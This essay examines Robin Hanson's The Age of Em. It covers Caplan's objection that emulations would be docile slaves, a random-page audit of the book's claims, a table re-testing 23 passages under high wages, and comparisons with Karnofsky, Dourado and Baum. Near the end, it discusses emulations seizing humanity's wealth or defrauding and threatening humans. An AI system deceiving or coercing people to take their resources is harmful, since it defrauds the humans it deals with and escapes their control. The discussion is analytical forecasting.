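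Hanson also said that most of his predictions would be the same whether new copies were slaves, received a gift of resources or started with a loan. Four years later, Caplan reached nearly the opposite conclusion, and their disagreement led to a test on random pages of the book.

### Would emulations be docile slaves?

Caplan objected in his review that employers would copy humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson then asked him to rank the book's accuracy against what tenured social science professors would have produced if given the same task. Caplan answered at Econlib (2016) that he would put it at the 20th percentile for accuracy, but at the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts. He wrote that at least 90 percent of the book's details would be wrong if employers copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves.

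He gave his reasons on the blog Bet On It. Most humans would feel little sympathy for emulations, so the law would not protect them, and humans would decide whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies would wake up in. Slave owners have usually had one selfish reason for restraint. They do not know how much each slave can produce, and if they set quotas too high, they punish people for failing to do the impossible. Copying would remove that uncertainty, because a firm could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and demand the same from all the others.

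Caplan argued at Econlib (2016) that owners would also profit more from slaves who obey without threats, because torturing and frightening workers uses up resources. He expected a large majority of emulations to be slaves with little human personality. He considered this a great outcome because humans would be rich and safe, and he doubted that emulations would be conscious.

Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *The Future of Slavery*, which reviews the economics of slavery. Slave owners have mostly used full control, backed by threats of pain, for simple work such as rowing galleys, mining and picking cotton. When work required judgement or gave slaves chances for sabotage, owners often left them some discretion and let them keep part of their earnings. Hanson expects full control to be inefficient for most emulations because their jobs would be complex. Debt would give investors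 most of what they want without hurting motivation as slavery does.

He also found little sign that buyers prized docility. Buyers in the American South paid more for slaves with artisan skills and for a guarantee that a slave would not fall ill or run away, but he found no data on docility itself. In personality research, docility correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive. Slaves made up about 10 percent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South, and make up about 0.3 percent of the world's population today.

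Those percentages are weak evidence about emulations because, as Hanson points out, copies of a single enslaved worker could fill a whole sector if the law allowed slavery. His better argument is that the first people scanned would be unlikely to agree if they expected slavery. Early scanning would destroy the brain, and he expects the volunteers to be successful people at the peak of their careers. This would protect emulations at the start, but Hanson admits that attitudes could change later.

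Caplan has good reason to expect employers to select for obedience, but he gives little evidence that they would select for it strongly enough to erase human personality. A milder version of his claim is more plausible and weakens the book's case less. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. Historians can still understand those men by comparing them with people today, and we could do the same with emulations somewhat more submissive and hard-working than modern employees.

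Slavery brings owners little profit when wages are near subsistence, and a commenter on Hanson's review of slavery added that even small monitoring costs could eliminate that profit. But docile slaves would need little monitoring, so low wages alone do not refute Caplan.

In the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson suggests that Caplan's fear is really about abundant labour. Workers are well paid today because employers have few substitutes for them. Caplan expects that if substitutes became plentiful, competition would produce docile slaves unless strong moral feelings stopped it. An equal allowance would keep labour scarce and let emulations keep their pay, so it would rule out slavery as long as the authorities could enforce the allowance.

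### Five random pages

Hanson could not see why most of the book's details should depend on docility. In the Overcoming Bias post *My Questions For Bryan*, his examples included how population growth affects wages and how a mind's speed relates to the length of its career. He therefore challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan limited the draw to the parts on economics, organisation and sociology, and a random number generator gave pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan quoted and commented on passages from each page, and lowered his estimate of how much of the book was wrong from 90 percent to 80 percent.

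In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson did his own count of Caplan's verdicts. Caplan had quoted 23 passages from the five pages, which by Hanson's count contain about 35 claims. Hanson set aside four of the passages: one that Caplan had said he could not judge, one where Caplan had disputed only the meaning of a word, and two that Hanson thought Caplan had misread. Caplan accepted seven of the remaining 19 and rejected 12, so by his verdicts 63 percent of them were wrong. He had called three of the seven "very vague, but ok".

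Six of Caplan's 12 rejections rested on his view that emulations would be docile. For example, he thought robot-like emulations would not form clans, disagree with one another or need excuses for missing work. Hanson calculated that without those six objections, Caplan would have judged the book only 31 percent wrong.

That figure assumes that Caplan would have accepted all six passages if he had expected emulations to have ordinary personalities. Without those six, he rejected six of the other 13, or 46 percent. Two more of his rejections rested on the related idea that emulations would be slaves who owned nothing. He accepted the passage about humans living safely as retirees only because docile emulations would not rebel. In total, nine of the 19 verdicts depended on docility or slavery. That share is far below 90 percent, but too large to support Hanson's view that docility hardly matters.

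Drawing pages at random is a good way to test how much of a book depends on a disputed premise, because neither side can pick the pages that suit its case. This sample was small, though. It covered three of the book's six parts, and one judge gave all the verdicts. Even if the 19 verdicts were independent, the margin of error would be more than 20 percentage points either way. They were not independent, since all six objections about docility came from pages 241 and 304, which discuss clans and identity. A different draw could easily have halved or doubled the number of docility objections.

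The two economists also used different standards. Hanson wanted Caplan to compare the book with the academic consensus, while Caplan mostly compared it with his own expectations.

The audit also did not test the prediction of low wages, because Caplan accepts it. On Econlib, he called the Malthusian model "the eye of the storm" in Hanson's analysis and agreed that it would finally apply once people could copy minds like software.

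### The same pages with high wages

Anders Sandberg, a futurist and computational neuroscientist who has long studied brain emulation, proposed a more general version of this test in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* on aleph.se: change the scenario's assumptions and see how much of it stays the same. He quotes a passage in which Hanson expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold.

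The table tests all 23 passages that Caplan quoted against the main case, an equal allowance with wages at ten times hardware cost. A passage "depends on the rule" if it fails in that case but would hold under another restriction that left emulations just as well paid.

| Page | Hanson's claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 | The economy grows much faster than today's, partly because competition removes inefficient methods sooner. | Depends on the rule | Growth is slow if the allowance is fixed and fast if it keeps rising. |
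| 189 | Less product variety and fewer separate local markets help innovations spread. | Weakens | Emulations with money to spare buy more varied goods. |
| 189 | Stronger urban concentration promotes innovation. | Weakens | Slower minds can work together from distant cities. |
| 189 | Firms copy their best teams whole and quickly displace weaker firms. | Depends on the rule | An equal allowance gives each team only a few copies. |
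| 189 | Most innovation consists of small improvements that people make in practice. | Survives | The evidence comes from past innovation, not from wages. |
| 216 | Well-designed computers protect emulations from theft, assault and disease. | Weakens | The defences still work, but a stolen copy is worth more. |
| 216 | Virtual meetings reduce traffic, so cities can grow much larger. | Weakens | Slower minds can use such meetings to live far apart. |
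| 216 | Most emulations live in a few huge cities, and only a few nations matter. | Weakens | Emulations have less reason to gather in one place. |
| 216 | Larger cities allow more social complexity. | Weakens | Cities have less reason to grow. |
| 241 | In mass labour markets, emulations take comfort in knowing that their clan planned most upsetting events. | Depends on the rule | No clan is large enough to serve a mass market. |
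| 241 | Large clans tend to supply the biggest labour markets, and small clans fill niches. | Depends on the rule | An equal allowance keeps every clan small. |
| 241 | A copied team keeps its friends, but must share its old neighbourhood or move to a replica. | Depends on the rule | A team with one or two copies seldom faces this choice. |
| 241 | Emulations in mass and niche markets both live differently from people today, but in different ways. | Depends on the rule | Without large clans, the two kinds of market differ less. |
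| 304 | Members of large clans feel secure in who they are, and feel like expatriates among other clans. | Depends on the rule | No clan has a vast number of members. |
| 304 | Copies that carry out a shared plan feel like one person, and clans discourage open disagreement. | Survives | Two copies are enough, whatever they earn. |
| 304 | Emulations can change bodies easily, so a particular body matters less to their identity. | Survives | Changing a virtual body is easy at any wage. |
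| 304 | Emulations stay loyal to brands, so sellers court young ones with many future copies. | Depends on the rule | No young emulation will have many copies. |
| 304 | Emulations never fall physically ill, so they may use brief mental illness as an excuse instead. | Survives | Emulations stay physically healthy at any wage. |
| 336 | Humans can keep substantial wealth and live like retirees. | Survives | Humans and emulations still rely on the same laws and markets. |
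| 336 | Few humans can compete for work, and those without assets or help are likely to starve. | Weakens | Scarce emulated labour leaves more work for humans. |
| 336 | Redistribution among humans does not discourage work, because nearly all of them are retired. | Weakens | More humans might have jobs. |
| 336 | Humans are mostly outsiders, because emulations live much faster. | Depends on the rule | Emulations close to human speed can work alongside humans. |
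| 336 | Humans eventually own only a small share of all wealth, because they invest worse and spend more. | Survives | These differences do not come from wages. |

Six passages survive, eight weaken, nine depend on the rule, and none fails outright. Neither Hanson nor Caplan made this comparison. The verdicts are the author's judgement on a small sample, and another reader could reasonably judge several passages differently.

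Pay itself directly affects only the passages on product variety and theft, while the scarcity of labour affects the two on human jobs and redistribution. The other 13 passages that weaken or depend on the rule do so because clans are small, growth is slow or minds run close to human speed.

If the government instead fixed total running time, let employers choose whom to copy, and made sure every copy kept its $10 an hour, large clans and widely copied teams would return. Seven of the passages that depend on the rule would then hold again, raising the total that hold from six to 13 out of 23.

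The passage about human jobs is hard to judge because nobody knows what an emulation would cost to run. The economist Peter St Onge, whose review Hanson summarises, expects it to cost very little compared with maintaining a human. An emulation earning ten times its hardware cost would get ten cents an hour if the hardware cost one cent, and few humans could live on that. If the hardware cost $1 an hour, the emulation would get $10, and many humans could compete.

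Human retirees might be safer if emulations ran more slowly. Caplan argued at Econlib that even if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's wealth, the chance per calendar year would be around 40 percent because emulations would run so fast. His figure implies about 100 generations a year. At a thousandth of that speed, the same reasoning gives a chance of about 0.05 percent a year. The risk over the whole era could still be large, because a slower economy would probably make the era last longer.

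No passage in the sample fails under high wages, but this is partly luck. The five pages cover growth, cities, teams, identity and retired humans, and none comes from the discussions of working hours, short-lived copies or farmer-like values, where Hanson relies more directly on low pay. The sample does show that different premises support different passages. Of the six passages that Caplan rejected because of docility, three still hold under high wages, and whether the other three hold depends on how the rule affects clans.

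### Digital people without subsistence wages

Another check is which of Hanson's ideas other writers keep when they do not assume that copied minds are poor. Holden Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), describes a future full of "digital people", computer simulations of particular people living in virtual environments. He assumes that they are conscious, have human rights and can do most of what humans do. If their rights were secure, they could be free from hunger, disease and every material need except computing power.

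| Topic | *The Age of Em* | Karnofsky's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | The economy doubles every month. | It could double every year or month until it reaches its limits. |
| Speed | Minds typically run about 1,000 times faster than humans. | Minds could run thousands or millions of times faster. |
| Temporary copies | Most emulations are short-lived copies. | People could make temporary copies, which retire at a slow speed. |
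| Learning from copies | Clans use their members' lives to give advice. | Copies make social science far more reliable. |
| Wages and hours | Most emulations are poor and work long days. | No equivalent |
| Population | About 1,000 clans earn most of the wages. | No equivalent |
| Place | Emulations crowd into a few dense cities. | Digital people could spread through the galaxy. |
| Values | Emulations think more like farmers. | No equivalent |

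The predictions that recur in Karnofsky's essay follow from being able to copy minds and run them at different speeds. Most of the predictions missing from it depend on poverty, or on competition determining who exists. This broadly agrees with the reasons Hanson gives for each prediction, but it is not independent evidence, because Karnofsky says *The Age of Em* inspired much of the essay and cites its chapters on speed, coordination and retirement. He also finds the book "overly specific" in many places and does not expect a real world of digital people to resemble it much.

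Karnofsky expects copying to produce explosive growth and a staggeringly large population. His essay also omits the step that matters most for wages, which is what would stop those copies from competing for work until they earned little more than the cost of their hardware. Human rights could protect them from torture or forced labour without raising their pay. His account therefore shows that copying and fast minds make sense in a comfortable society, but not that such a society would stay comfortable if copying were unlimited.

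Karnofsky worries more about control than about poverty. Whoever runs a virtual environment could program it to reset to an earlier state whenever a different leader or religion began to gain power, and so preserve a dictatorship for a very long time. Restrictions on copying could add to this danger, because a government that could measure every mind's running time would already have much of the power such a dictatorship needs. Karnofsky notes that people could use the same technique to make basic rights permanent.

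Karnofsky's companion piece, *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, imagines someone who makes a temporary copy of themselves to write half of a report before a deadline. The copy wakes in a hotel room, learns that it is the temporary one and objects. It can finish the work and then either have a good dinner and end that night or retire to a slower community. It can also refuse and live on at normal speed, but then neither version may ever make a temporary copy again.

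Nobody in this story is close to subsistence. The person makes a copy because of a deadline, which could happen at any wage, but would need one only now and then, so temporary copies would exist without being the majority. The right to refuse would also slow both of them down under an equal allowance. If the allowance were 1.25 subjective years per calendar year and the copy chose to stay, each would run at less than two-thirds of human speed.

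In the companion piece's other sketch, adventurous rich people become digital first, followed by the terminally ill, then by people whose employers want them to keep up with digital colleagues, and finally by whole families. The resulting population is much like today's. Hanson's 1,000 clans arise instead from employers copying whoever is most productive. An equal allowance would produce a population closer to Karnofsky's, provided most people chose to take part.

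Two other writers doubt parts of the low-wage story. Neerav Kingsland, an education reformer whose review Hanson summarises, suggests that copying oneself might become taboo, like teenage pregnancy. Hanson answers that taboos against having children did not keep most people above subsistence before the industrial era. A few people willing to copy themselves could also defeat such a taboo.

In *The behavioral economics of strong AI*, Dourado accepts that copying would make labour cheap but expects much less demand for emulations than Hanson does. Emulations would have feelings, so customers would have to be polite to them, managers could not monitor them constantly without upsetting them, and many people would feel bad about paying them only subsistence wages. Ordinary software causes none of these problems. Travellers, for example, replaced human travel agents with websites that list flights,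 not with artificial agents that chat. Dourado therefore expects average income to rise a great deal even as the value of labour falls, even counting artificial minds that matter morally.

Low demand alone would not make emulations well paid. Investors would make fewer copies, but if copying were free, they would still make them until the wage was close to hardware cost. Dourado's argument is a better reason to expect a small population of emulations than a rich one. Any rise in average income would have to come mostly from capital, or from people sharing what they own.

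### Would another author predict the same things?

In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Baum (2017) praised Hanson's book as by far the most detailed description of an emulation society. But he warned that "different authors would often reach different conclusions about the same topic", and he found some of the extrapolations strained. He also thought the book's long discussions of prediction markets and of auctions for combinations of items reflected Hanson's own tastes. Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Baum on Age of Em* that futurists usually imagine better machines but no better institutions, and that a more competitive world should adopt both.

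This disagreement does not depend much on wages, because well-paid emulations might use prediction markets as readily as poor ones, and both might reject them. A prediction that does not require low wages can therefore still be doubtful because the original reason for it was weak.

For example, the passage saying that retired humans could keep substantial wealth survives in the table, but Baum thinks it far too optimistic. He argues that if emulations are much cleverer than humans and want profit, they could trick or threaten humans into giving up what they own. Hanson answers that, historically, less clever people have usually kept their wealth, and that intelligence and wealth are only weakly linked today. This is reasonable evidence about differences among humans, but the gap between humans and emulations could be much larger. If emulations ran 1,000 times faster than humans, they could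 spend almost three subjective years planning a fraud for every calendar day. At close to human speed, as in the main test case, they would lose that advantage, but they could still be more able than most of the people they dealt with.
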